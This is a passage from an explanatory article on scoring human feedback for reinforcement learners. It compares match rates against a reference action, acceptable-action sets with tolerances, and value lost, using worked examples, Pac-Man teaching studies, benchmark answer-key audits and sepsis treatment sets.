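# Scoring human feedback by value lost rather than by match to a reference action

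## Feedback labels, action values and three ways to score them

In machine learning, human feedback is information a person gives a system about how it should behave. The person may show the system what to do, approve or reject what it just did, or say which of two attempts was better. The system, called the learner, adjusts its behaviour in response. Engineers use human feedback to train language models, robots and game-playing programs when they cannot write the goal as a formula.

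People make mistakes, so whoever collects feedback wants some measure of how good it is. Counting how often a person agrees with a reference answer works well only when each decision has exactly one right answer and the wrong answers are all about equally bad. In many decisions, two actions may be equally good, so a person who picks the "wrong" one does no harm, or a single mistake may do more harm than a hundred others together. Measuring that harm requires a way to say how much each action is worth. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how systems learn from reward, provides one.

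### What an action is worth

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the robot is in a *state*, which is whether its battery is high or low. It takes an *action*, such as searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, or going back to base to recharge. It then receives a numerical *reward* (one for each can, minus three if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot) and enters its next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in every state, possibly with some randomness. This setup is a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

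Searching on a high battery brings in cans but may leave the battery low, so the reward of the moment is not all that counts. What counts is the *return*, the total from now on:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 later rewards count almost as much as the next one.

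The *action value* Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The *state value* V*(s) is the action value of the best action in that state.

Q*(s,a) = E[R₁ + γV*(S′)]

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) over all actions a

E stands for the average over chance, and S′ for whichever state comes next. Each definition leans on the other, which looks circular, but for a finite problem with γ below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. The *value lost* by choosing a, which the literature also calls regret, is then

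value lost = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

The value lost is zero if a is as good as any available action, and positive otherwise. Subtracting the action's value from V*(s) removes the effect of how good or bad the situation already was, so someone who names the best move in a hopeless position loses no value.

An exercise in the same chapter illustrates the definition. An agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left pays 1 and then 0 on the way back to the start, while right pays 0 and then 2 on the way back. The action values are 1 + γ²V* for left and 2γ + γ²V* for right, so they differ by 2γ − 1. With γ = 0.9, a person who recommends left gives up 0.8. With γ = 0.5, that person gives up nothing, and below 0.5, recommending right is the mistake. Whether a label is an error therefore depends on how much the future matters, so γ has to be fixed before anyone can score the label.

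The 0.8 is the value lost by going left *once*. An agent that goes left every time gets a return of about 5.3 instead of the available 9.5, a loss of 4.2. Q* is calculated on the assumption that the agent acts optimally after the labelled action. This assumed later behaviour is the *continuation policy*, and a different one gives different numbers.

At γ = 0.5 left and right are both optimal, and ties like this are common. A problem's optimal state values are unique, but its optimal policies may not be, because several actions in a state may reach the same maximum value. In the chapter's gridworld, an agent moves north, south, east or west on a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it was, while any move out of one special cell in the top row gives a reward of 10. The agent can reach that cell from the bottom left corner by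 moving north and east in any order. North and east both lead to cells worth 16.0, so both have an action value of 0.9 × 16.0 = 14.4. South and west run into the edge, so their action values are about 12.0 and choosing either loses about 2.4. If the answer key lists only north, a person who answers "east" gets the same mark as one who answers "south" or "west".

Any policy that chooses only among the best actions is optimal, whatever probability it gives to each. So if "north" and "east" are both best actions, a person can say "north" one day and "east" the next and be right both times.

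### Kinds of label

A *label* is one piece of human feedback about one decision. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts their feedback along nine dimensions, including whether it is absolute or relative and how many answers the person can choose from. For scoring, the most important difference between labels is what the person endorses by giving them.

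The simplest label is a *named action*, where the person says or shows what to do in a given state. Imitation learning uses these labels. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, mention a quadrotor that learned to fly down a forest trail from pictures taken by cameras on a hiker, each labeled with the hiker's walking direction. A named action can be used directly in the formula for value lost.

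An *approval or rejection* judges an action the learner has already taken. In *FRESH* (2020), a method for turning these judgments into extra reward, a human operator can call an action good or bad, answer "not sure", or skip it. Much like value lost, the judgment is about how good the action is, regardless of how good the state is. Rejections are hard to score because they rule out one action without endorsing another, so a scorer needs a convention for what the person would have wanted instead.

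An approval can also mean different things. Zhang and colleagues describe several interpretations, each built into a different learning method. Some methods treat the button press as the reward itself. TAMER, an algorithm from 2009, treats it as roughly the action value under a policy that the trainer has in mind. COACH, from 2017, treats it as the *advantage* of the action over the learner's current policy, meaning how much better it is than what the learner would usually do. Under that last interpretation, a trainer can correctly approve a mediocre action because the learner used to do worse, then stop approving it once the learner does it every time. A scorer who penalizes this trainer for the value lost has misread the label. Silence can be a label too, and in one experiment that Zhang and colleagues recount, the experimenters changed its meaning by changing the trainers' instructions,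 and the learner had to interpret it accordingly to perform well.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a *correction* as a change that improves a stretch of the learner's behaviour. When they simulated corrections with an expert program, they kept only those that raised the return. A correction only has to improve on what the learner did, so a sound one can still lead to an action that gives up value.

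A *rating* is a number assigned to behaviour. The same study simulated ratings from 1 to 10 by sorting returns into ten bands of equal width, so a simulated 7 corresponds to a fixed range of returns. Human ratings have no such fixed meaning, and people tend to give more positive than negative feedback. Someone must also choose a threshold before a rating can count as approval. A *preference* is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better, or that they are equal, and it usually compares whole stretches of behaviour instead of single actions.

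For all these differences the labels have a common form. Jeon and colleagues, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), treat each one as a choice from a set of options. For a comparison the set holds two behaviours, for a demonstration every possible way of doing the task, and for a physical correction every possible push on the robot. The chance that a person picks an option grows with its reward r:

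P(option) ∝ exp(β · r(option))

β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this model to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

This is an assumption about people, and it implies that two options with the same reward are equally likely to be chosen, whatever β is. If exactly two actions tie for best and the answer key lists only one, even a flawless labeller will agree with the key only half the time on average.

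### Five decisions, two annotators

This example uses an invented task with five states, s1 to s5, and the same three actions in each. It assumes that every action value is known exactly. This is a strong assumption, since people are usually asked for feedback because nobody has the reward function, let alone the values. An answer key lists one *reference action* per state, which a scorer treats as the right answer. Two annotators, A and B, have each named the action they think is best in each state.

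| State | Q* of Left | Q* of Right | Q* of Wait | Reference action | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 90 | 90 | 60 | Left | Right | Left |
| s2 | 79 | 80 | 40 | Right | Left | Right |
| s3 | 50 | 70 | 70 | Wait | Right | Wait |
| s4 | 85 | 84 | 83 | Left | Left | Left |
| s5 | 10 | 95 | 90 | Right | Right | Left |

In s1 and s3, two actions tie for best, but the key lists only one of them. In s2, the top two actions differ by one point, but Wait is much worse. The *stakes* in a state are the difference between its best and worst action values. They are 85 in s5 but only 2 in s4, where even the worst action loses little.

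There are three ways to score these ten labels:

- The *match rate* is the share of an annotator's labels that name the reference action.
- The *set-based score* is the share that name any action in the *acceptable set*, which holds every action that counts as correct in that state: the exactly optimal ones, or all those within a stated tolerance of the best.
- *Value lost* charges each label the difference between V*(s) and the action value of what it endorses, and takes no notice of the answer key.

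The ranking of A and B depends on the score used. B does much better than A on match rate but much worse on value lost.

Which verdict to use depends on what the score is for. In their 2024 survey, Metz and colleagues list seven qualities of feedback, ranging from how easy it is to give to how much it tells the learner. They don't list accuracy separately but include it under precision, together with consistency, and they define precision as giving the same feedback when asked again. By that definition, an annotator who alternates between Left and Right in s1 is imprecise, even though neither answer loses any value. An annotator who always says Left in s5 is perfectly precise, however much value Left loses there.

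Value lost is surely the right score for comparing annotators, perhaps to decide whom to trust with difficult cases, because it directly measures how serious their errors are. But the comparison is fair only if the annotators faced similar decisions. An annotator who saw only states like s4 could not have lost much value by guessing.

An interface test instead measures whether people manage to convey what they mean. If a confusing screen makes people press Left when they intend Right, a slip in s4 is as informative as a slip in s5, but the total value lost would mostly depend on which decision the slip happened to affect. A count of errors seems better for this purpose. However, errors should be counted against the action the person intended, which neither the answer key nor the action values contain. In s1, for example, a set-based score misses a slip from Right to Left, and the slip even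 improves the match rate.

Someone who filters training data has to decide whether to keep each label. Deleting every label that differs from the key would throw away sound answers in s1 and s3, and would treat a one-point loss in s2 like the much larger loss in s5. Value lost distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't measure whether the learner needed the label. A faultless answer to a question the learner has already mastered loses no value, but it adds very little.

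## Counting matches with one reference action

To calculate a match rate, a scorer chooses a reference policy, looks up its action in every labelled state, and counts how often the label agrees. The reference policy can be a program that has learned the task or a rule worked out by hand. When the labels are approvals and rejections, approving the reference action or rejecting any other action counts as agreement.

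In the running example, A matches the key in s4 and s5, scoring 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. B matches it everywhere except in s5, scoring 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. A loses one point in total from three misses, while B loses 85 points from one.

People use the match rate anyway because it requires only one reference action per state, with no rewards, discount rate or action values, and gives a percentage that is easy to compare with others. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) scored people this way in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Twenty students taught a program to solve Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. Ten students approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and the other ten recommended left or right.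 Bignold and colleagues chose Mountain Car partly because they had an optimal policy to compare the advice with. They found that the students who recommended actions were more accurate than those who judged them.

Match rates are harder to compare when some labels name an action and others approve or reject the learner's action. With four possible actions, someone who names actions at random matches the reference action a quarter of the time, while someone who approves and rejects at random is right half the time. Someone who rejects every move can do better still, with a match rate of 70 percent if the learner takes the reference action in only 30 percent of states.

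### The consistency parameter C

Some learning methods use an assumed match rate to decide how far to trust a teacher. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced one such algorithm, Advise. Earlier methods mostly turned "right" and "wrong" labels into extra reward, but Advise treats them as direct evidence about which action is best. Its only setting is the consistency C, the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. A teacher with C = 1 is always right, one with C = 0.5 is no more accurate than chance, and one with C = 0 always gives the opposite of the correct label.

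Suppose a teacher has approved an action r times and rejected it w times. If the action is good, the probability of those labels is C^r (1 − C)^w. If it is bad, the probability is (1 − C)^r C^w. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule for updating a probability on evidence gives

P(good) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d), where d = r − w

With C = 0.8, three approvals and one rejection give d = 2, so the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With the same labels from a teacher with C = 0.55, it is only 0.60. Only the difference d between approvals and rejections counts, so an action with ten of each has a probability of 0.5, the same as an action with no labels. The learner chooses actions by combining this probability with what it has learned from its own experience.

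A bad estimate of C can therefore waste good labels. Suppose an engineer sets C from the match rates in the running example, so C is 0.8 for B and 0.4 for A. One approval from A would then lower the probability that an action is good from 0.5 to 0.4. The learner would treat A as usually wrong, although A's five labels lose one point of value in total.

Griffith and colleagues knew that a state can have several optimal actions, but for simplicity they assumed that the teacher knows only one. To make this true in their experiments, they subtracted 10 points of reward from the extra actions wherever several were optimal, so that only one best action remained. This is legitimate when testing an algorithm, but someone who scores people on an existing task usually can't change the task to give each state a single best action.

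Griffith and colleagues used simulated teachers to vary C in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured the reward a learner collected over 300 games, on a scale where a learner with no teacher scores zero. In Pac-Man, a flawless teacher who judged every move produced a score of 0.77. With C = 0.55 the score was 0.21, a surprisingly large gain from a teacher barely more accurate than a coin flip. With a teacher who had C = 0.8 but judged only half the moves, the score was 0.13. Random errors tend to cancel when the learner gets many labels for the same move, so more labels can make up for some inaccuracy.

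Other learners need much better teachers, so a match rate of 75 percent may be excellent or useless depending on the learner. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, simulated a robot that wipes a table and receives advice a quarter of the time. At C = 0.75 or 0.8 the robot did about as well as it did alone, while at C = 0.95 it did nearly as well as with perfect advice. One likely reason it needs better advice than Advise does is that it always obeys, even when the advice is bad, whereas Advise discounts feedback according to C. When Cruz and colleagues made the robot ignore three quarters of the advice, it coped much better with unreliable teachers. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found a sharp threshold in a task with two actions, balancing a pole on a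 cart. With random feedback at every step, all four of the methods they tested did worse than learning alone, but raising C from 0.5 to 0.51 put one of them slightly ahead.

In all these simulations, a teacher with C = 0.8 is as likely to be wrong about a trivial decision as about a critical one. In the table-wiping task, the penalty is 0.01 for an extra step and 1 for a failure, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, but C is the same for both. Zhang and colleagues note that C takes human error into account only coarsely. In the running example, B has a match rate of 0.8, and so would someone whose only miss was A's one-point slip in s2. The simulations average over many such teachers, so they give little information about a particular person whose few mistakes happen to lose a lot of value.

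### Twenty-six people and a simulated teacher

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) were among the first to try the same algorithm with labels from people. They expected people to be useful teachers, but worse than a simulated one.

The game was Pac-Man. The player gains 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per time step and 500 for being caught by a ghost. The experimenters made five-minute videos of their own games, some won and some lost. Twenty-six volunteers played for a few minutes, did a practice round, and then judged the moves in two videos, each on a different board. After each move they could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither. On average they gave no feedback 30 percent of the time.

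The simulated teacher judged the same moves. Cederborg and colleagues built it by running Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values by trial and error, until it found a policy that always won. The teacher approved a move if this policy would have made it and rejected it otherwise, but gave no label to moves that had not come up in its own training. Its match rate against that policy is therefore 100 percent by construction, and a person who approves any other winning move scores lower.

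New learners then played 1,000 games with each set of labels. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for every teacher, including the simulated one. Q-learning always solves these boards eventually, so the researchers averaged each learner's performance over all 1,000 games so that faster learning would produce a higher score.

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
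| Simulated teacher with one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher raised the average by 18 points on each board. People with open-ended instructions raised it by 36 on board 2 and by 59 on board 3. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend at most about 7 points either way, so chance variation between training runs doesn't explain the difference. But those intervals count 30 runs with one person's labels as 30 separate samples, so they understate the uncertainty about how a different group of people would have done.

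Cederborg and colleagues examined individual labels and found that the simulated teacher had rejected moves that also won, by a different route. It was right in the dangerous moments when only one move escapes the ghost. The formula for C shows how the mistaken rejections could do harm. At C = 0.7, one rejection lowers a winning move to 0.3, while an unjudged move stays at 0.5. Until its own experience corrects this, the learner is more inclined to try an unknown move, which may be a blunder, than the rejected winning move.

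This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The abstract says that people "might" have done better because they don't discourage other ways of winning, while the conclusion states this as fact. Cederborg and colleagues could have tested it by adding a simulated teacher that approves every winning move and changing nothing else. Without that comparison, at least two other explanations remain possible. The simulated teacher was silent about moves it had never encountered, so people may have done better because they judged more of those moves, or more useful ones. People may also have done better because they approved moves more freely. Cederborg and colleagues also trained learners on labels that approved every move in the videos and on labels that rejected every move. Approving everything worked significantly better because the recorded moves were better than random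 ones. Anyone who approved freely therefore had an advantage on these videos, whether or not they could tell one winning route from another.

The last two rows of the table come from a second round, in which the volunteers judged mirror images of the same videos. Half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only when sure it had made the best move. The other half were told that silence would mean it could have done better. They were to press "correct" for reasonably good moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes.

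Cederborg and colleagues discuss the results as an effect of silence, but the instructions also changed the standard that people applied. The first group was supposed to approve only the best move, much as the simulated teacher did, and its labels were about as useful as the simulated teacher's. The second group could approve any reasonable move and did almost as well as people with open-ended instructions. These results fit the idea that rejecting good alternatives makes feedback less useful. They also fit the generosity explanation, since the stricter group had less reason to press "correct".

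In all these conditions, learners did better if they treated silence as approval, even when the teachers had been told that silence meant a poor move. Zhang and colleagues describe this experiment and conclude that the learner must adjust its interpretation to the instructions, but that conclusion doesn't fit the result. Cederborg and colleagues caution that treating silence as disapproval might work better in a task where most of the judged moves are bad.

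Yu and colleagues later saw people beat a simulated teacher again. Ten volunteers each trained learners five times on a small Pac-Man board. The simulated teacher seldom advised moving towards the ghost, but people sometimes did, to reach food sooner. Yu and colleagues gave the same explanation, also without testing it, that the simulated teacher's feedback was based on only one of many winning policies. Their set-up makes this explanation harder to apply, because favouring one action counted against all the others, whoever the teacher was. A person could favour different moves on different visits to a state, but couldn't approve two at once.

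Some later simulations also kept the convention of one right action. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), the simulated teacher for *Policy Shaping*'s algorithm approved the one advised action in each state and rejected everything else. Other researchers have moved away from this convention. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, extended policy shaping with a neural network that treats each yes or no as a noisy sign of whether the action was optimal. Metz and colleagues experimented with simulated ratings based on the optimality gap, which is how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of a strong expert's estimated values. Two equally good routes can therefore get the same rating.

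### When the reference action is wrong

So far the reference action has always been good, and the match rate has gone wrong by penalizing other good actions. If the reference action is bad, the match rate also credits people for choosing the same bad action. Suppose the key for the running example mistakenly listed Left in s5 instead of Right. B's match rate would rise to 5 out of 5 and A's would fall to 1 out of 5. B's label in s5 would still lose 85 points, but it would count as correct, so a scorer who looks only at disagreements would never examine it.

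The policy that Bignold and colleagues treat as optimal for Mountain Car is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving, and in either direction when it is standing still. This gets the car out of the valley, but not always by the quickest route. Once the car is far enough up the left slope to reach the goal on its next run, continuing left wastes time. With the usual settings of the problem, a car at position −0.9 that is moving left at a speed of 0.02 reaches the goal several steps sooner if it immediately accelerates to the right. The car loses a point for every step, so a student who says "right" there gives better advice than the rule but is marked wrong. The experimenters had also explained the rule to the students beforehand, so the match rate mostly measures how well the students followed instructions.

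A reference policy can also be excellent in the states it usually visits but useless in others. Cruz and colleagues trained 100 simulated robots to wipe a table, a task with a shorter and a longer route to completion. A robot that collected one of the largest rewards had specialized in the shorter route and had never visited some of the other states, so it had no basis for preferring one action to another there. As an adviser, it helped new learners only slightly. A robot that had explored both routes made a better adviser, even though it had collected much less reward during its own training.

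This matters for scoring because learners' mistakes lead them to states that an expert avoids. Labels from those states may be the most useful, but the expert's reference action is least reliable there. The scorer should leave such states out of the match rate, or find another reference for them, and report how many there were. As a safeguard of this kind, Cederborg and colleagues' simulated teacher gave no label for moves it had never encountered.

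Answer keys for language models have the same weakness. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether AI systems can apply written rules to particular cases. These benchmarks score models rather than human teachers, but the scoring works in the same way. One of them, RuleArena Tax, asks how much tax someone owes. One step on the tax form is to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The program that produced the reference answers left out the second half of that instruction. In one case it calculated 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090 and carried the negative number forward instead of entering zero. The rest of the return comes to $703, so the key lists a refund of $387 for someone who owes $703, and a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong.

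Correcting this one line changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then rescored three language models' existing answers. GPT6 Luna went from 241 accepted answers to 261, Gemma 4 31B from 195 to 220, and Haiku 5.5 from 209 to 224. The order of the three stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to 4. One of Haiku's answers went from accepted to rejected, because it had matched the faulty reference answer only when other calculations happened to make up the difference.

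A reference program can give the correct answer and still be wrong. In another tax benchmark, the reference program should have allowed a $2,000 exemption for the taxpayer and another for her dependent father. It counted the father twice and left out the taxpayer. The total is still the correct $4,000, but the program may fail for other families. Rerunning a program to check that it reproduces the reference answer doesn't expose such errors, because the program repeats them. Xiao and Cai found the faults by going back to the written rules and the facts of each case.

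Xiao and Cai also found faults in the step that compares an answer with the key. One scorer deleted decimal points before reading the number, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and rejected it, although the reference was $259,487. After they fixed this and a fault in how the scorer handled zeros, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model. Another scorer left out every question for which it had no recorded answer. When they counted those questions as zero, Gemma's score fell from 58 percent to 47 percent. The same choice arises when people skip decisions. If the scorer leaves out skipped decisions, someone who labels only the easy cases can get a very high match rate.

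A wrong reference answer does more harm if someone passes it on as an example or a hint. Xiao and Cai tested this with 69 bankruptcy cases in which a benchmark supplies intermediate amounts as solved steps. Some of these amounts are too low because the reference calculation applied an exemption once where the benchmark's own annotations allow it more than once. Xiao and Cai asked three models for a final figure and specified who owned what, so that each case had a definite answer. Haiku got 50 of the 69 cases right with the original amounts, 68 with recalculated amounts, and 69 with none. The other two models were barely affected. With recalculated amounts instead of the originals, one went from 66 to 68 and the other from 65 to 64. Each model answered each version only once, so these small differences mean little, but Haiku's drop is hard to dismiss.

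A scorer who finds a wrong reference action can correct it and recalculate every match rate from the stored labels, as Xiao and Cai did with the tax answers. This works as long as the question doesn't change. If the annotators lacked a rule or fact they needed, adding it changes the question, and someone has to collect the labels again.

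## Deciding which actions count as acceptable

A set-based score stops penalizing sound answers that differ from the reference action, but someone first has to decide which actions are acceptable. This requires knowing how all the actions in a state compare, not just which one a good policy would take.

### Ties and tolerances

The simplest rule is to accept every action whose value exactly equals the highest action value in the state. In the running example, this adds Right in s1 and Right in s3 to the answer key. A named both, so A's score rises from 2 out of 5 to 4 out of 5. B's score stays at 4 out of 5.

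Requiring acceptable actions to tie exactly for the best value is usually too strict. Computers round numbers, so two equally good routes may come out as 14.4000 and 14.3999. A difference can also be real but too small to matter. In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) point out that when a program recommends treatments to doctors, the difference between the top few may not be medically significant, and the doctor may have information the program lacks, such as which side effects a patient would rather avoid. In a web navigation experiment, they found that people who received hints listing several good actions did better than either people or the computer alone.

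A scorer can allow for small differences in two ways. An additive tolerance accepts every action that gives up at most e points:

Q*(s,a) ≥ V*(s) − e

A proportional tolerance accepts every action that gives up at most a fraction z of the state value:

Q*(s,a) ≥ (1 − z)V*(s)

These are the acceptable sets in the running example under each rule:

| | Exact ties | Within 2 points | Within 2 percent |
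|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Left, Right | Left, Right | Left, Right |
| s2 | Right | Left, Right | Left, Right |
| s3 | Right, Wait | Right, Wait | Right, Wait |
| s4 | Left | Left, Right, Wait | Left, Right |
| s5 | Right | Right | Right |
| Score of A | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Score of B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Either tolerance forgives A's one-point slip in s2 and still counts B's answer in s5 as wrong.

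The main argument for a proportional tolerance comes from medicine. Suppose action values are chances of survival in percent. With a fixed tolerance of e = 5, a doctor may lower a fairly healthy patient's chances from 90 to 85, and a very sick patient's from 10 to 5. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, object that a margin harmless for a healthy patient may be devastating for a sick one. With a proportional tolerance of z = 0.05, the margin is 4.5 points for the healthy patient and half a point for the sick one.

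This argument is weaker than it looks, because five extra deaths per hundred patients are the same loss in either group, yet the proportional rule tolerates nine times as many extra deaths among the healthier patients. Adding up losses requires a point of value to mean the same thing everywhere, and if it does, an additive tolerance seems the better default. Milani Fard and Pineau used a proportional tolerance, but they said they did so because it made the derivations cleaner.

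A proportional tolerance also fails when values are negative. In Mountain Car, the car loses a point per step, so without discounting a position 50 steps from the goal has a state value of −50. With z = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 × −50 = −45. The best action is worth −50, so no action is acceptable. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't really solve this. In a task that never ends, it raises all the values equally, which changes how large a gap 10 percent allows. In a task that ends, it can change which action is best, because the learner collects the constant again for each extra step. An additive tolerance works with negative values, although e has to change whenever the units of reward do.

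Evaluators should set the tolerance before seeing the labels, then check whether the verdict depends on it. In the running example, the suboptimal actions lose 1, 1, 2, 5, 20, 30, 40 and 85 points. Any e from 5 to just under 20 gives the same sets, so that range is a natural place to draw the line. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest a similar way to choose sets, by making the gap between the worst accepted action and the best rejected one as wide as possible. The choice of e hardly affects the comparison between annotators here. A scores 5 out of 5 for any e of at least 1, while B stays at 4 until e reaches 85.

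### Small losses that add up

A learner can do badly even if every label is within the tolerance. Take a task with 50 steps and no discounting. At each step the learner chooses between two actions that lead to the same next step, but one earns 3 points and the other earns 2. A label recommending the 2-point action loses only 1 point of value, because Q* is calculated as if the learner acts optimally from then on. With e = 1, that label is acceptable at every step. A learner that always follows such labels loses 1 point 50 times and ends with 100 points instead of the best possible 150.

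A proportional tolerance has the same flaw. With z = 0.05, the 2-point action is acceptable as long as the 1 point it loses is at most 5 percent of what the remaining steps are worth, which is true for the first 44 steps. A learner that takes the 2-point action at all 44 ends with 106 points, a loss of 29 percent, although the tolerance was meant to limit the loss to 5 percent.

The trap is that Q* gives each action credit for a perfect future, while the learner's actual future may use the tolerance again and again. Tang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage, using an identity that relates a policy's total loss to the losses of its individual choices. If every accepted action is within e of the best, the learner loses at most e at the first step, γe at the second, γ²e at the third, and so on. The total is at most

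e / (1 − γ)

With e = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100 points. To guarantee a total loss of at most 2 points at the same discount rate, the scorer would have to set e to 0.02, which would make A's answer in s2 wrong again. The bound is a worst case, and the real loss is smaller if few states have a tolerable but inferior action.

A learner that can return to earlier states may earn nothing even if each of its actions is acceptable. Tang and colleagues describe a task with two states and γ = 0.9. Going right from the second state earns 1 point and ends the task, while going left leads back to the first state. Going left once only delays the reward by two steps, so its action value is 0.81, which is acceptable with z = 0.2. But a learner that always goes left from the second state never earns anything.

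The remedy is to judge a whole collection of acceptable sets by the worst policy it permits. Milani Fard and Pineau introduced this idea and Tang and colleagues adopted it. Let π(s) be the acceptable set in state s. The worst-case values are

V^π(s) = the smallest Q^π(s,a) over all actions a in π(s)

Q^π(s,a) = E[R₁ + γV^π(S′)]

These are the equations for V* and Q* with "largest" changed to "smallest" and the choice limited to accepted actions. The collection is near-optimal if V^π(s) is at least (1 − z)V*(s) in every state. Checking this is no harder than solving the original task. Milani Fard and Pineau show that one can find the worst policy that uses only accepted actions by flipping the sign of every reward and solving for the optimal policy over those actions.

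Choosing the sets is harder, because accepting an inferior action in one state leaves less room to accept inferior actions in others. In the 50-step task, 5 percent of 150 is 7.5 points, so the 2-point action can be acceptable at seven steps but not at eight, and there are many ways to choose the seven. Milani Fard and Pineau describe two collections of sets that are each near-optimal but whose union is not. Their search for the largest near-optimal collection takes exponentially longer as the task grows, but it can handle a few hundred combinations of state and action.

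Tang and colleagues propose a faster method, which they call near-greedy. It accepts an action if

Q^π(s,a) ≥ (1 − z)V*(s)

The left side is now the worst-case value, so it already accounts for the tolerance that later choices may use. If the task has no loops and no negative rewards, working backwards from the end always gives exactly one solution, and the best action is always acceptable.

In the 50-step task with z = 0.05, the 2-point action is unacceptable in the last six steps. With seven steps left, it is acceptable because it leads to a total of 20 instead of 21, which is just above 95 percent. The next earlier step at which both actions are acceptable comes with 14 steps left, and there are seven such steps in the whole task. The worst possible total is 143, a loss of 4.7 percent.

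A more cautious rule, which both papers call conservative, assumes that later choices will always lose as much value as the tolerance allows. In the 50-step task, this rule never accepts the 2-point action. Tang and colleagues found similar results when they compared the methods on an eight-by-eight grid with several nearly equal routes to a goal. The conservative rule accepted no alternatives, and for z below 0.04, sets built from Q* exceeded the permitted loss and were only slightly larger than the near-greedy ones.

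The near-greedy rule can contradict itself when a task has loops. In the two-state task, if going left isn't in the set, it is worth 0.81 and should be added. Once it is in the set, its worst-case value falls to 0 and it should be removed. Tang and colleagues found that their method usually converged on such tasks when γ and z were small. They also suggest including the time step or the number of previous visits in the state, so that the learner never returns to the same state.

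Near-greedy sets suit a program that offers a doctor several treatments, because any combination of choices is safe, but they are awkward for marking individual labels. In the 50-step task, a label recommending the 2-point action is marked right with 14 steps left and wrong with 13, even though it loses 1 point either way. It seems fairer to mark each label against a set built from Q*. The scorer can then calculate the worst-case value of those sets separately to check whether a learner could safely follow every accepted label.

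### Acceptable treatments for sepsis

Tang and colleagues also tried near-greedy sets on the treatment of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. They used the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,883 died. They sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states and considered one decision every four hours. The 25 actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In each state they generally allowed only the actions that doctors had taken there at least five times. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, with γ = 0.99.

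With z = 0.05, half of the states had more than one acceptable action. The researchers then estimated how well patients would do under each policy, using test patients and two statistical methods:

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Best action only | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Any action in the near-greedy set | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The test patients' actual average was 73.1. By these figures, allowing a choice lowers the value by 8 percent under one method and 3 percent under the other, although Tang and colleagues describe the range as roughly 5 to 8 percent. The figures don't test the worst-case guarantee, because the researchers spread 99 percent of the probability over the accepted actions and so estimated the value of a mixture of accepted treatments, not of the worst one.

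They also found more acceptable actions for healthier patients than for sicker ones. They attribute this to the choice of treatment mattering less when a patient is stable. That may be so, but a proportional tolerance would tend to produce this pattern anyway, because it allows a margin of 4.5 points in a state worth 90 and only 1 point in a state worth 20. An additive tolerance would show whether the sicker patients really had fewer good options.

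In some states, the acceptable set contained both no treatment and very high doses of fluid and vasopressors, because their estimated values were nearly equal. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. The estimated values could also be wrong, since doctors typically give the highest doses only to the sickest patients. Any error in the values carries over to the acceptable set, and a set that contains both extremes is a good reason to check the values.

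### Chess endings, where every acceptable move is known

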